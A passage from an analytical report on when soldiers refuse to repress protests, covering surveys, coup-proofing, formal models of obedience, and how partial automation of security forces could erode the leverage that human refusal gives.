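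In an experiment before the main question, Grewal randomly assigned 1,659 of the respondents to read one of four true statements or none.

| Statement | Effect on the share expecting restraint |
|---|---|
| Protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | About 10 points higher among conscripts, 8 lower among volunteers |
| The opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Lower, but only among officers |
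| Russia, the army's main supplier, is concerned about the protests | About 7 points lower |
| The United Nations supports the protests | No detectable change |

By rough calculation, each group contained only about 110 conscripts, so the 10-point rise among them could be chance. The 18-point gap between conscripts and volunteers is harder to dismiss as chance. It suggests that an appeal to brotherhood works on soldiers who come from the same civilian population as the protesters and expect to return to it, but may remind professionals that they are different. The results for officers fit Albrecht and Ohl's account, since civilian control threatens officers' privileges but has little effect on privates.

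Grewal's finding about nonviolence is less secure. Respondents who saw the protests as entirely peaceful were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was 35 points. But the sample had only 70 senior officers. If about 15 percent of them saw some violence, as in the whole sample, the 35-point difference depends on the answers of about ten people. Officers who already wanted a crackdown may also have been more likely to see the protests as violent.

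The soldiers' past also mattered. In 1992 the army cancelled an election that Islamists were about to win, and the civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people. Respondents who now opposed that coup were about 5 points less inclined to expect repression, but only if they were old enough to have lived through the war.

The sample is probably not representative, and some respondents may not have been soldiers at all. Only about 72 percent of those who said they were soldiers passed the question about ranks, compared with 37 percent of civilians. If every real soldier knew the answer and impostors did as well as civilians, more than a fifth of those who passed were impostors, though the other checks will have caught some of them. The survey also began the day before Bouteflika resigned, so nearly all the answers came after the army had abandoned him. They help explain the army's restraint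 over the following year better than its decision to abandon him. Nobody ordered the army to fire, so the respondents' prediction that soldiers would refuse was never tested.

Soldiers' sympathies may depend on which part of a country they come from. The German migration site ffm-online reports that, in a survey by Grewal, Tunisian officers from the neglected interior, where many protests began, were almost twice as likely to side with protesters as officers from the coast.

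### What American troops say about unlawful orders

United States law requires troops to disobey clearly unlawful orders. For *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, Carpenter and Santoso surveyed 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, shortly after President Trump sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration arrests. Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025), which ran the poll, describes the remaining 80 percent as understanding their duty to uphold the constitution and human rights.

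Far fewer said they would refuse particular orders. Between a third and a half said they would disobey if told to torture prisoners, to starve or shoot civilians, or to use a nuclear weapon against a city. The answers also depended on what the troops had just been thinking about. When the question about the nuclear bomb came first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first written about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points.

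These shifts could mean that legal training would lead more soldiers to refuse. They could equally mean that many soldiers have no settled view, so that a commander who speaks last and calls the crowd terrorists could persuade them to obey. Even if a third of a unit refused, its commander could send the other two thirds.

Some troops would confront their superiors, while others would ask questions, create diversions, leave without permission or become "violently ill". Most of these are ways of avoiding the order that the next unit would not notice. Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that one soldier's disobedience, even if indirect, makes it easier for others to disobey, and that refusal is most effective when it is open.

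Soldiers' answers to researchers are weak evidence of what they would do under orders. Respondents may overstate their willingness to disobey because they risk little, have time to think and do not hear the men beside them start to fire. Those who fear their own government may instead hide that willingness. Differences between groups in these surveys are therefore more informative than the overall share of soldiers who say they would refuse.

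### What the defectors do next

In *The Dark Side of Defection*, Ashley (2026) examined nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013 and found that if the security forces had defected, coups and civil wars were significantly more likely afterwards and the new governments were less democratic. Ashley argues that defectors have their own motives and the opportunity and armed strength to act on them.

The Philippines fits this finding. Officers from the circle that had plotted against Marcos helped bring about democracy and were then among the main threats to it, though it survived. They plotted against his successor, Corazon Aquino, who survived several coup attempts in less than four years. During the most serious, in December 1989, American fighter jets flew over Manila in support of her government.

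The Egyptian army refused to shoot protesters for Mubarak but later acted to defend its own power. Neu (2018) describes how the generals appointed themselves to run the transition, took over legislative powers, influenced the new constitution and, in July 2013, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The following month, security forces killed at least 800 people when they broke up a protest camp of his supporters in Cairo. Grewal attributes the army's change partly to threats to its interests and partly to what the generals had learned from the first uprising.

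Ashley's result does not mean that movements would do better without defectors. The comparison covers only successful revolutions, and those that won without defection may have faced weaker rulers or had stronger organisations, either of which could make a new democracy safer. Armies that intervene during an uprising may also be those most prone to coups anyway. A movement whose opponent is ready to order a massacre may have to choose between a fragile democracy and defeat. Neu still thinks activists should seek defections, while preparing for soldiers who try to control what follows.

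Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) argue in *Clouds with silver linings* that mass mobilisation shapes whether a coup leads towards democracy. The form of defection may also matter, because a general who brings over a whole division can demand a share of power, while a colonel who keeps finding reasons not to fire has little claim on the next government. If so, quiet shirking, which coders are most likely to miss, would also be the safest form of defection for a new democracy, though Ashley's comparison does not test this.

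Capsat has now used its leverage twice. Its mutiny in 2009 helped bring Rajoelina to power, and in 2025 it removed him.

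## How rulers recruit and organise forces that will not refuse

Rulers know that soldiers may refuse to shoot, so many recruit and organise their forces to make refusal less likely. They give commands to relatives, draw troops from a single ethnic group, hire foreigners, or set up several forces that watch one another. Much of this is coup-proofing, which makes it harder for the armed forces to seize power, but some of it also makes soldiers more willing to act against a crowd.

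Forces recruited from a ruler's relatives are the nearest observed comparison to enforcers who never refuse, such as machines. The comparison works fairly well for protesters, because someone who expects the other side to open fire has the same reason to stay at home whichever she faces. It works less well for the ruler, because he has a limited number of relatives and they have interests of their own, while the rest of his army remains as unreliable as before.

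### Forces tied to the ruler in person

Personalised security forces are those whose commanders owe their posts to the ruler in person and not to an institution. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, by John Chin, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, measures how they affect protest in about 280 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010. A statistical model turns the answers to five questions into a score for each regime in each year:

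- Has the ruler created a paramilitary force loyal to him personally?
- Does he control the security services directly?
- Can he choose who holds high military office?
- Has he purged officers whose personal loyalty he doubted?
- Does he promote officers for their loyalty?

Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8 percent of the years in the sample. That risk fell by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, or more than a third, when a regime's personalisation score rose by one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average regime to one more personalised than five in six. Controlling for any of forty other factors did not change the finding.

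Chin and colleagues studied 181 uprisings and found more repression where security forces were more personalised, after adjusting for the level of repression in the three years before each uprising. The difference was large in the first year of an uprising and had disappeared by about the fifth.

Personalised forces also made a transition to democracy less likely. Transitions happened in about 2 percent of years, and the reduction was 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points in the main models. It cannot be that large for an average regime, because the chance of a transition would fall below zero. In two more flexible models the reduction was about 1 and 1.4 points, which is still large compared with 2 percent. But the analysis includes years without any protest, so it does not show that uprisings against personalised forces fail more often. Part of the effect may be that fewer uprisings happen.

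According to the study's appendix, however, personalised forces suffer more defection once protests break out. A ruler who reserves the best pay and promotions for one part of his forces gives the rest less reason to defend him. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with loyal tribesmen and kin from Tikrit. Its members had better equipment and training than the regular army. They could expect little from any other government and defended his through repeated uprisings, but ordinary soldiers had much less to lose if it fell.

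Forces organised this way are likely to split. In Libya in 2011, members of Muammar Gaddafi's own clan in the air force and the army leadership reportedly stayed loyal while other units broke away, and a civil war followed. According to Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping, Part II*, the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin concludes that personalist regimes are especially prone to rebellions by breakaway parts of their armies.

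Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023) note in *The dictator's legionnaires* that dictatorships have gradually become more personalised. That trend fits the falling success rate of protest but not the record number of campaigns in the 2010s, since personalised forces ought to deter uprisings. Either something else encouraged people to protest, or the deterrent weakened after the period these data cover.

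### Rival forces and specialised forces

Some rulers use counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed forces under separate commands so that each can stop the others from staging a coup. Findings on such divided forces seem to conflict. Dahl links counterbalancing to more defection, because it creates grievances and makes rival units hard to supervise.

Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better*, studied nonviolent uprisings from 1975 to 2006 and found that defection was least likely when there were about two effective armed organisations. It was more likely when the force was barely divided, and also when it was highly divided, in which case some units take the chance to join the protesters.

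Dworschak argues that the effect depends on why a government divides its forces. A ruler who fears a coup keeps them weak and discourages them from training together. Other governments divide their forces so that each can specialise, for instance in war or riot control. Dworschak calls this differentiation. Soldiers trained and equipped to handle a crowd are less likely to conclude that they are on the losing side.

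Under President Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia's army was well funded and its brigades exercised together, while the Interior Ministry kept separate forces for unrest. Soldiers resented being ordered to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but they obeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poorly funded. In 2011 the first units to defect were those least able to cope with a riot.

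To test the argument, Dworschak scored each country's forces with this formula:

Differentiation = 2√j + Σs²

Here j is the number of forces and s is each one's share of all personnel. A single force scores 3. Five forces score about 5 if the largest has 70 percent of the personnel and the others share the rest equally. Squaring the shares gives a big army with small specialised units a higher score than rival forces of equal size to one another. The formula cannot measure a government's motives, so Dworschak combined it with an estimate of the country's coup risk, assuming that governments safe from coups divide their forces to specialise.

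When coup risk is near the bottom of its range, the model's predicted risk of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76 percent with an undivided force to 14 percent with a moderately differentiated one. The other two rows of the table apply the model's average estimates to higher levels of coup risk.

| Coup risk | Undivided force (score 3) | Moderately differentiated forces (score 5) |
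|---|---|---|
| Very low | 76% | 14% |
| Median | about 42% | about 16% |
| Very high | about 3% | about 21% |

Dividing the forces lowers the risk of defection in the first two rows of the table and raises it in the last, which would explain the disagreement. Dahl's result concerns rulers who feared their own armies, and these rulers belong near the bottom. Lutscher's U-shape may combine both effects, if the first division brings specialisation and later ones bring rivalry.

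The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Coders recorded defection in only 22 percent of campaign-years, so a prediction of 76 percent is surprisingly high for a country with almost no risk of a coup. That prediction comes from the edge of the data, where both scores are near their minimum, and it assumes that the campaign has foreign support, which raises it. Dworschak puts the probability that differentiation lowers defection where coup risk is low at 98 percent, but the probability that division raises defection where coup risk is high at only 83 percent. A specialised riot squad that quietly shirked would also appear loyal in these data.

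### Do conscripts refuse more often?

Protesters tend to trust conscripts. In 2011 the Tunisian activist Yassine Ayari said that the army would stay out of the uprising because its soldiers were "ordinary citizens coming from working-class districts" who served for only a year.

During the Algerian protests of 2019, Cebul and Grewal (2022, *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*) reminded some survey respondents that the army consists largely of conscripts. Those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Across countries from 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. It was also associated with larger protests, more defection and more success.

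The strongest evidence on what soldiers themselves do comes from *Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025), which examined daily records of more than 36,000 protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence of less violence where a larger share of the population served. Governments with conscription were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters in the first place.

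The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Most protest days involve only small protests, and an army that breaks these up without hesitation might still refuse to kill hundreds of people in a revolution. People may also take more risks where they trust the soldiers. Conscripts would then face protests that nobody would have dared to start against professionals, and they could be more reluctant to use violence even if they use it about as often. But activists may also overestimate how likely conscripts are to refuse.

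Whether people protest depends partly on whether they expect soldiers and police to refuse orders. The same could be true of machines. People might stay at home if they expected a machine force never to refuse, even if it were unreliable, and a reliable one might not deter people who believed they could disable it.

### Sudan's officers and Bahrain's foreign recruits

Ethnic stacking means recruiting or promoting soldiers from the ruler's own ethnic group. According to Mehrl and Escribà-Folch's review of earlier research, its record is mixed, because ethnically divided forces are more likely to use violence against mass protests but also more likely to split or defect.

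The effect of ethnic stacking may depend on which ranks a ruler fills. In *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, Allen (2019) examined Sudan under Bashir, who gave most of the top military posts to Arabs from the Nile valley north of Khartoum. The three tribes at the centre of this elite made up about 5 percent of the population. Bashir also forced out as many as a third of all officers in his first five years. These measures protected him from coups. His government used militias recruited by tribe for war and repression in rebellious regions, because its regular forces, which relied on broad conscription, were costly and fought poorly.

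Omar al-Bashir ruled Sudan for thirty years before his generals removed him in 2019. The generals' background gave them a stake in their group's power, but they could try to preserve that power without him.

Foreigners have fewer ties to the country they police. A foreign recruit has no relatives in the crowd, owes his livelihood to the ruler, and would be easy for a new government to single out. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch provide the strongest cross-national evidence on foreign recruitment, covering 1946 to 2010. They find that dictators whose rule is more personalised are more likely to recruit foreigners, and that dictatorships with foreign soldiers have had fewer coups and mass uprisings. Some of the difference may have other causes, since a ruler who can afford foreign soldiers can often afford to buy off his citizens too.

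Bahrain is the clearest example. Its Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population, and after a coup attempt in 1981 and an uprising in the mid-1990s it kept Shia out of the armed forces and relied on foreigners instead. The Gulf states publish no figures, so Barany drew on more than 150 interviews for *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (2020). He reports that non-Bahrainis made up 64 percent of the National Security Agency's staff in 2009, and that the security forces as a whole employed 10,000 Pakistanis. Recruiters for the Bahrain National Guard advertised in Pakistani newspapers (Al Jazeera, *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown*, 2011).

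During Bahrain's 2011 uprising, the campaign that broke the 3.5 percent rule, the government used mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters, according to Barany. Louer (2013), in *Sectarianism and Coup-Proofing Strategies in Bahrain*, writes that the security forces defended the monarchy "without any qualms".

Foreign recruits helped to defeat an uprising in Bahrain, though they did not prevent it. How much they contributed is hard to say, because local Sunni soldiers obeyed too and Saudi troops arrived during the crisis.

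Bahrain's monarchy evidently thought its recruitment method worked. A commission appointed by the king urged it to bring all communities into the security forces, but four years after the uprising the police and army were still almost exclusively Sunni, according to Human Rights First's *Four Years On, U.S. Should Push Bahrain to Reform Security Forces*. The government instead recruited more foreigners, many of them from the Baloch people of Pakistan and its neighbours. The Middle East Institute's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability* explains that loyal recruits were hard to find at home.

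### What loyal forces cost

Rulers cannot easily secure obedience by recruiting foreigners, as Bahrain did, partly because local soldiers resent being passed over. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, studied countries around the world from 1948 to 2015 and found that mutinies became more likely after a government began to recruit foreigners. They argue that local soldiers feared for their pay and promotion. Once the foreigners were established, they seemed to have a calming effect. Wars were associated with mutinies only in states without foreign recruits, perhaps because foreigners took on duties that local soldiers disliked.

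A ruler who replaced his soldiers and police with machines in stages would cause the most resentment early on, while he still depended on people who expected to lose their jobs.

Harkness (2018), in *Statistical Tests*, used data on African militaries to examine what happens when rulers build ethnic armies out of a diverse officer corps. Officers who expect to lose their posts have a reason to strike first, and later research cites Harkness's work as evidence that attempts to build ethnic armies provoke coups. Chin and colleagues note that personalising the forces raises the risk of a coup while the process is under way and lowers it once the process is complete. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer, but the general risk of a coup stays high.

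Switching to an automated force would also risk a coup during the change, and could make a later coup easier. A plotter in an ordinary army has to persuade or deceive other units, any of which may refuse. If the machines obeyed whoever held the controls, he would need only the controls, though it is disputed whether they would obey in this way. A ruler could guard against this by dividing the machines among several operators, but the operators might resent the arrangement.

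Forces chosen for loyalty have also tended to be badly informed. A ruler cannot know what his soldiers think, so he picks them for traits that are hard to fake, such as kinship, often at the expense of ability. Saddam's reliance on his own tribe and region left his security services with too little information about everyone else, and forces that lack such information tend to repress people indiscriminately. In Bahrain, most of the Pakistani personnel spoke only basic Arabic and struggled to deal with the public.

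Chin and colleagues think a force's inability to tell organisers from bystanders matters less against an unarmed crowd than against guerrillas. They quote a former mercenary in Libya who found it "very easy" to disperse protesters in Tripoli by killing a few at the front. But if repression can backfire, such a force may create new opponents by attacking bystanders.

This problem would probably be smaller with machines, since cameras and phone records can identify people whom a foreign recruit could not question. But a ruler who used them would also lose a warning, because hesitation among conscripts shows him that an order is unpopular while he can still withdraw it.

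The last drawback is that the ruler depends on a small group. A ruler who trusts only one clan has to keep it satisfied, and its members know how much he needs them. A ruler with an automated force would depend on the technicians and suppliers who kept it running. If a supplier were abroad, another government might be able to cut off spare parts or software during an uprising.

A ruler who recruits trusted forces from a clan is limited by the clan's size. The three tribes at the top of Bashir's army made up 5 percent of Sudan's population. Machines would not have this limit, because a ruler with enough money and a willing supplier could keep buying them.

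## Formal models of obedience, with part of the force automated

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines in stages would for some time command a force in which some units could refuse orders and others could not. Formal models help in analyzing such a force. They reduce a conflict to a few players, list what each can do and what each stands to gain or lose, and work out what happens if everyone acts in their own interest. Their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions, but theorists have to state those assumptions, so readers can check which would fail if the soldiers were machines.

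### Soldiers who can set a price

Police and secret services do most of the everyday repression in dictatorships. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that these forces have too few people and too little equipment to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so a ruler who faces a mass uprising needs the army. But an army strong enough to put down an uprising could also threaten him.

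Svolik's model has two players, a government and its army, with the risk of an uprising in the background. The government decides how far to rely on soldiers for repression. The soldiers then demand something in return, such as money, control over their own affairs or a say in policy. If the government defies them, they may intervene. What happens depends on how much the ruler needs them:

- If he hardly needs them, he can keep them weak and out of politics. Ben Ali did this in Tunisia, but when protests overwhelmed his police, the army chief refused to help and he fell.
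- If he cannot do without them, he has to accept whatever they ask. In 1936 Cuba's president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress, which expected a coup otherwise, complied.
- Between these extremes the two sides test each other, which Svolik calls "brinkmanship bargaining". Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, forced out one army chief in 1998, when he was still popular after a landslide victory. By the time he tried to dismiss the next one, in 1999, his popularity had waned, and the army deposed him.

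Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, concludes that armies are most likely to intervene when the threat of an uprising is intermediate, and finds support in data on military interventions. Soldiers have little power over a government that faces a small threat. When the threat is very large, they get what they want without a coup.

A ruler and his soldiers cannot rely on a bargain with each other, because nobody can enforce it. The ruler can promise soldiers privileges during an uprising and take them back once it ends, as Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) note in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*. Soldiers who expect this have less reason to help him.

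Automation breaks the assumption that only a force with interests of its own can defeat a mass uprising, because a ruler does not have to promise a machine anything. A small police force with enough machines might also control a crowd that would once have required the army. The ruler could then keep his army as weak as Tunisia's was without running the risk that Ben Ali ran.

Partial automation could raise the risk of a coup even if no soldier feared for his job. If a ruler who gives his army everything it wants because he cannot do without it buys enough machines to need it less, but not enough to manage without it, he will be tempted to defy it while it can still remove him. He will then be in the middle range, where intervention is most likely in Svolik's model.

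### Armies that outlive their rulers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of step-by-step AI development, describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or let others overthrow it. The paper argues that automation would weaken both restraints.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) gives officers the added option of letting others overthrow the ruler. In earlier theories, rulers usually put protection against coups first, but choose competent officers when they face a strong threat from outside the regime. Paine objects that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers can let a ruler fall and lose little themselves, even if they would never stage a coup.

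The players are again a ruler and an army. The ruler chooses either a competent army or a personalised one. The army then learns how much it values the ruler's survival, and decides whether to fight the uprising, defect or stage a coup. In the appendix, *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"*, Paine works through a simpler version without coups, in which the ruler's chances of survival are:

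With a competent army: p − t/m

With a personalised army: q

Here p and q are the chances that each army would defeat the uprising if it fought. The competent army values a new government at t and the current ruler's survival at most at m. A personalised army expects nothing from a new government, so it always fights.

The formula for the competent army comes from comparing its two options. If it defects, it gets t for certain. If it fights, it wins with probability p, and only then gets v, the value it places on the ruler. It therefore fights only if p × v is greater than t. If v is equally likely to be anything from zero to m, the army fights with probability 1 − t/(pm). Multiplying this by p gives the probability that it fights and wins, p − t/m.

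Suppose a competent army would win 90 percent of the time if it fought, and a personalised army 60 percent. If a new government would be worth 40 percent of m to the competent army, that army fights 56 percent of the time and the ruler survives 50 percent of the time. He would do better with the personalised army. If the protesters want to disband the army and put its officers on trial, so that a new government is worth only 10 percent of m to the competent army, that army fights 89 percent of the time and the ruler survives 80 percent of the time.

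Paine concludes that competent armies stay loyal only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite. The same reasoning explains why campaigns promise officers amnesty or secure careers, since such promises raise t. In the full model, a strong uprising also makes a coup less attractive, because officers who seized power would have to face the uprising themselves. Officers with middling prospects under a new government therefore prefer a coup when the uprising is weak and defection when it is strong.

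Machines have no careers to protect, so their t is zero. If they also fought as well as a competent army, a ruler would no longer face the choice between competence and loyalty that Paine's model is based on.

Another part of the appendix models something closer to a mixed force. The ruler divides one budget between a competent army and a personalised paramilitary before he knows what kind of uprising he will face, and later sends in whichever unit gives him the better chance. Paine assumes that the paramilitary, which is the loyal unit, always gets less fighting strength than the army for the same money. If machines replaced the paramilitary and became as effective as soldiers for the same money, the ruler would have no reason to pay soldiers to deal with crowds.

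Until then, a large budget makes the choice easier because a rich ruler can afford both a large army and loyal forces. Iraq's army grew from about 50,000 people in 1968 to almost a million in 1988, while oil money also paid for loyal paramilitaries. After a long war with Iran and then United Nations sanctions, Saddam Hussein could no longer pay for both, so he put loyalty first. By the same logic, a rich state could add machines to its existing army, while a poor one would have to spend less on soldiers to pay for them.

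### Spending more on security and getting less

Svolik and Paine both deal with what *Preventive Repression* (2018) calls "politics", in which security agents use their position to gain at the ruler's expense. The paper calls the other main problem "corruption", which Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) model in *Strength in Numbers?* with a ruler and one security agent, such as an army or a secret police.

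The ruler gives the agent a budget, B. The agent spends part of it, S, on security and keeps the rest, and the ruler cannot see how much it keeps. Each unit of real spending raises the ruler's chance of survival by α, which stands for the agent's competence. If the ruler falls, the agent loses a share γ of what it kept. The remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. The agent does best for itself by spending:

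S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or nothing, if the result is negative. Even an agent that would lose everything with the ruler (γ = 1) keeps half the budget. It spends money on security only to protect what it has taken, and if it took nothing it would have nothing to protect.

The ruler also wants to keep some of his wealth, so he chooses the budget with the best combination of wealth and safety. The table shows his choice when his wealth and the agent's competence are both 1, the highest values the model allows.

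| Share of its gains the agent would lose if the ruler fell (γ) | Budget | Spent on security | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.08 | 8% |

The model gives low chances of survival because it is so simple, but the direction of the results is informative. As the agent depends less on the ruler, the budget rises and security falls. A less dependent agent spends nothing on security until it has a lot to lose, so the ruler must pay more to get any protection. At a share of 50 percent or less, no budget can save the ruler.

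Dragu and Gieczewski therefore advise researchers to be wary of treating high spending as a sign of strength, especially where no unusual threat explains it. One of their examples is Russia's army in Ukraine in 2022, which was weakened by corruption although it had better equipment at the outset. The other is East Germany in October 1989, when local offices of the Stasi, the secret police, ignored an order from the country's leaders to begin mass arrests. The Stasi example fits the model only loosely, because those officers refused an order, while the agent in the model just keeps money.

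A machine cannot steal from its budget. If the same budget all went into security, the ruler in the first row would survive half the time instead of a quarter. But people would still order and maintain the machines, and Russia's experience suggests that good equipment does not eliminate corruption. An official could inflate a contract, or a technician could sell the spare parts, and the ruler might not find out until an uprising.

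### An illustration with ten units

In all three models, the force that meets the crowd acts as a single player, so the models cannot show what happens when some units obey and others refuse on the same day. The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, covers that case.

Suppose a ruler has ten units and needs six of them to obey. Automated units always obey, and each human unit refuses with probability one half. Assume first that the human units decide independently.

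Suppose a ruler needs six of his ten units to obey, and each human unit is equally likely to obey or refuse, independently of the others. With no automated units, five or fewer obey in 638 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, so he loses 62 percent of the time. If three units are automated and always obey, he needs only three of the seven human units, and he loses in 29 of 128 outcomes, or 23 percent. With five automated units, he loses only if all five human units refuse, which is a 1 in 32 chance, and with six he never loses.

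The last column of the table shows a second version, in which the human units either all obey or all refuse, with equal probability.

| Automated units | Human units | Human units he needs | Ruler loses, if human units decide independently | Ruler loses, if human units act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 23% | 50% |
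| 4 | 6 | 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On average, half of the human units refuse in every row, so their refusal rate does not show that their leverage is disappearing. In the last row, soldiers still make up 40 percent of the force, but their obedience no longer matters to the ruler.

If units decide independently, the human units' joint leverage declines with each unit that is automated, but the leverage of a single human unit changes little at first. The chance that its decision settles the outcome is 25 percent with no automated units, 27 percent with one or two, and 23 percent with three. It then falls to 16 percent with four, 6 percent with five and zero with six. A commander who judged automation by his own unit's influence would have little reason to object until the fourth unit was automated.

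Soldiers would also lose bargaining power before they lost all influence over the outcome. Gehlbach and colleagues summarise a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others in which a ruler needs the support of some members of a larger group. A rival can offer these supporters more, but cannot guarantee that they will keep their places once he takes power. In a simple version, the ruler can therefore keep their loyalty by giving up a share of his revenue equal to the share of the group he needs. If he needs six of ten units and all are human, he gives up 60 percent. If five are automated, he needs only one of the five human units, and the share falls to 20 percent, not counting the cost of the machines.

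### When soldiers act together

If the human units act together, automating the first five units does not change the ruler's chances, but automating the sixth makes him safe. Soldiers could see that they can still bring down the ruler with half the force automated, then lose that power when one more unit is automated.

In a fully human army, it hardly matters whether units act together, and the ruler loses slightly less often when they do. With five automated units, acting together raises the ruler's risk of losing from 3 to 50 percent. A campaign facing a partly automated force would therefore have more reason to seek a public signal that many units could follow at once, such as a general's broadcast.

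Real armies fall between the two versions, because soldiers watch one another but do not all move together. If the units acted together in half of all uprisings and independently in the rest, a ruler with five automated units would lose 27 percent of the time. The result also depends on how willing the soldiers are to refuse orders. If each human unit refused independently with a probability of 80 percent, the ruler would lose 33 percent of the time with five automated units but would still be safe with six.

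The refusal rate would probably change as the force became more automated. Gehlbach and colleagues set out a version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a leader relies on two powerful supporters. The leader always survives if both help him, sometimes if only one does, and never if neither does. Helping is a burden to the supporters. If one helper is unlikely to be enough, each helps only if he expects the other to help, so they may both help or both stay away. But if one helper would probably be enough, each helps whatever he expects of the other, at least if anyone who stays away gets no reward.

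Machines would make it more likely that a ruler could survive with only a few human helpers. Soldiers who would once have refused together might then each decide that the ruler would survive and that obeying was safer. If so, their leverage could disappear well before the sixth automated unit arrived.

### Operators, sabotage and the size of the crowd

The ruler is completely safe with six automated units only on the assumption that they always obey. Machines that did would still depend on people, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty at all, because autonomous systems can develop in ways that a regime can neither predict nor punish.

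If one team of operators controls all six automated units and refuses half the time, the ruler loses half the time, because the four human units cannot make up for the missing six. The operators now have the leverage that soldiers used to have. A ruler could choose, pay and watch a small team more carefully than an army, so the team would probably refuse less often, but a single refusal would be enough to bring him down.

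A refusal by maintenance crews, power workers or suppliers would matter more in a months-long campaign than on the day of a crackdown, because a fully charged machine with no recent faults might run for some time without them.

Sabotage could disable many machines at once if they shared a network. If the network had a 10 percent chance of failing on the day, a ruler with six automated units would lose 10 percent of the time. With three automated units and independent human ones, he would lose about 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent without the risk of network failure. In both cases he would still be much safer than with ten human units. Protesters would need to disable the network more than 62 percent of the time to make a ruler with six automated units worse off than one with ten human units.

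If a plotter captured the control system, the damage would be greater, because the ruler would then face six hostile units with at most four of his own.

The number of units the ruler needs also depends on the size of the crowd. If a larger crowd meant he needed eight units instead of six, at least two of the four human units would have to obey. If they decided independently, he would lose 31 percent of the time, or 94 percent if he needed all ten units. A large enough crowd could therefore restore the leverage soldiers had lost to automation, unless the ruler could add machines as fast as the crowd grew.

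Surveillance could have the opposite effect. If it let the police arrest organisers early and keep the crowd small, the ruler might need only three units to obey. With ten human units deciding independently, his risk of losing would fall from 62 to 5 percent, even though half would still refuse on average and none were automated.

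## Machines already used in policing and protest control

In the ten-unit illustration, every unit was either human or automated. The machines that police forces use in late 2026 are harder to classify, because they work alongside people. A camera can pick an organiser out of a crowd, but police officers still have to be willing to arrest her. A drone that drops tear gas reduces the number of people who have to obey, because one pilot can do some of the work of a line of riot police.

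| Function | Deployment | Date | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Police face recognition in Heilongjiang, China | Contract of August 2018 | Desk officers to read the results, patrols to make arrests |
| Predicting trouble | Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Since about 2016 | Officials who question or detain the people it flags |
| Dispersing crowds | Tear-gas drones in Tirana, Albania | November 2026 | Drone operators, riot police on the ground |
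| Arresting | Drone that took a knife from a suspect in Sacramento County, California | June 2026 | Negotiators, a pilot, deputies |
| Lethal force | Armed ground robots in Ukraine | Since late 2024 | Remote operators, mechanics |

### Identifying and flagging people

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One, from Heilongjiang province, required a face-recognition system that covered at least 30 million people, nearly the population of the province.

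A contract shows what equipment the police wanted but not how well it worked. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) cites reporting by The New York Times that smart glasses used by Chinese police could identify people only if they stood still for several seconds. Billboards that displayed the faces of jaywalkers relied on staff who sorted through photographs by hand. The technology has improved since, but governments still have a reason to exaggerate what it can do, because a camera deters anyone who believes it works.

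The Integrated Joint Operations Platform comes closest to predicting protest. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), it reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Officials sometimes intervene based on uncertain probabilities. The platform flags individuals, which is easier than forecasting when a crowd will gather. A government that doesn't mind detaining the wrong people can also tolerate many false alarms.

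Democracies use related tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including American licence-plate readers, British face-recognition vans, Russia's Sfera and the Chinese platform. One recurring weakness was that users failed to follow the procedures meant to keep a human in control. An officer who approves a list of names without reading it can still refuse, but in practice he is no longer judging whether he should.

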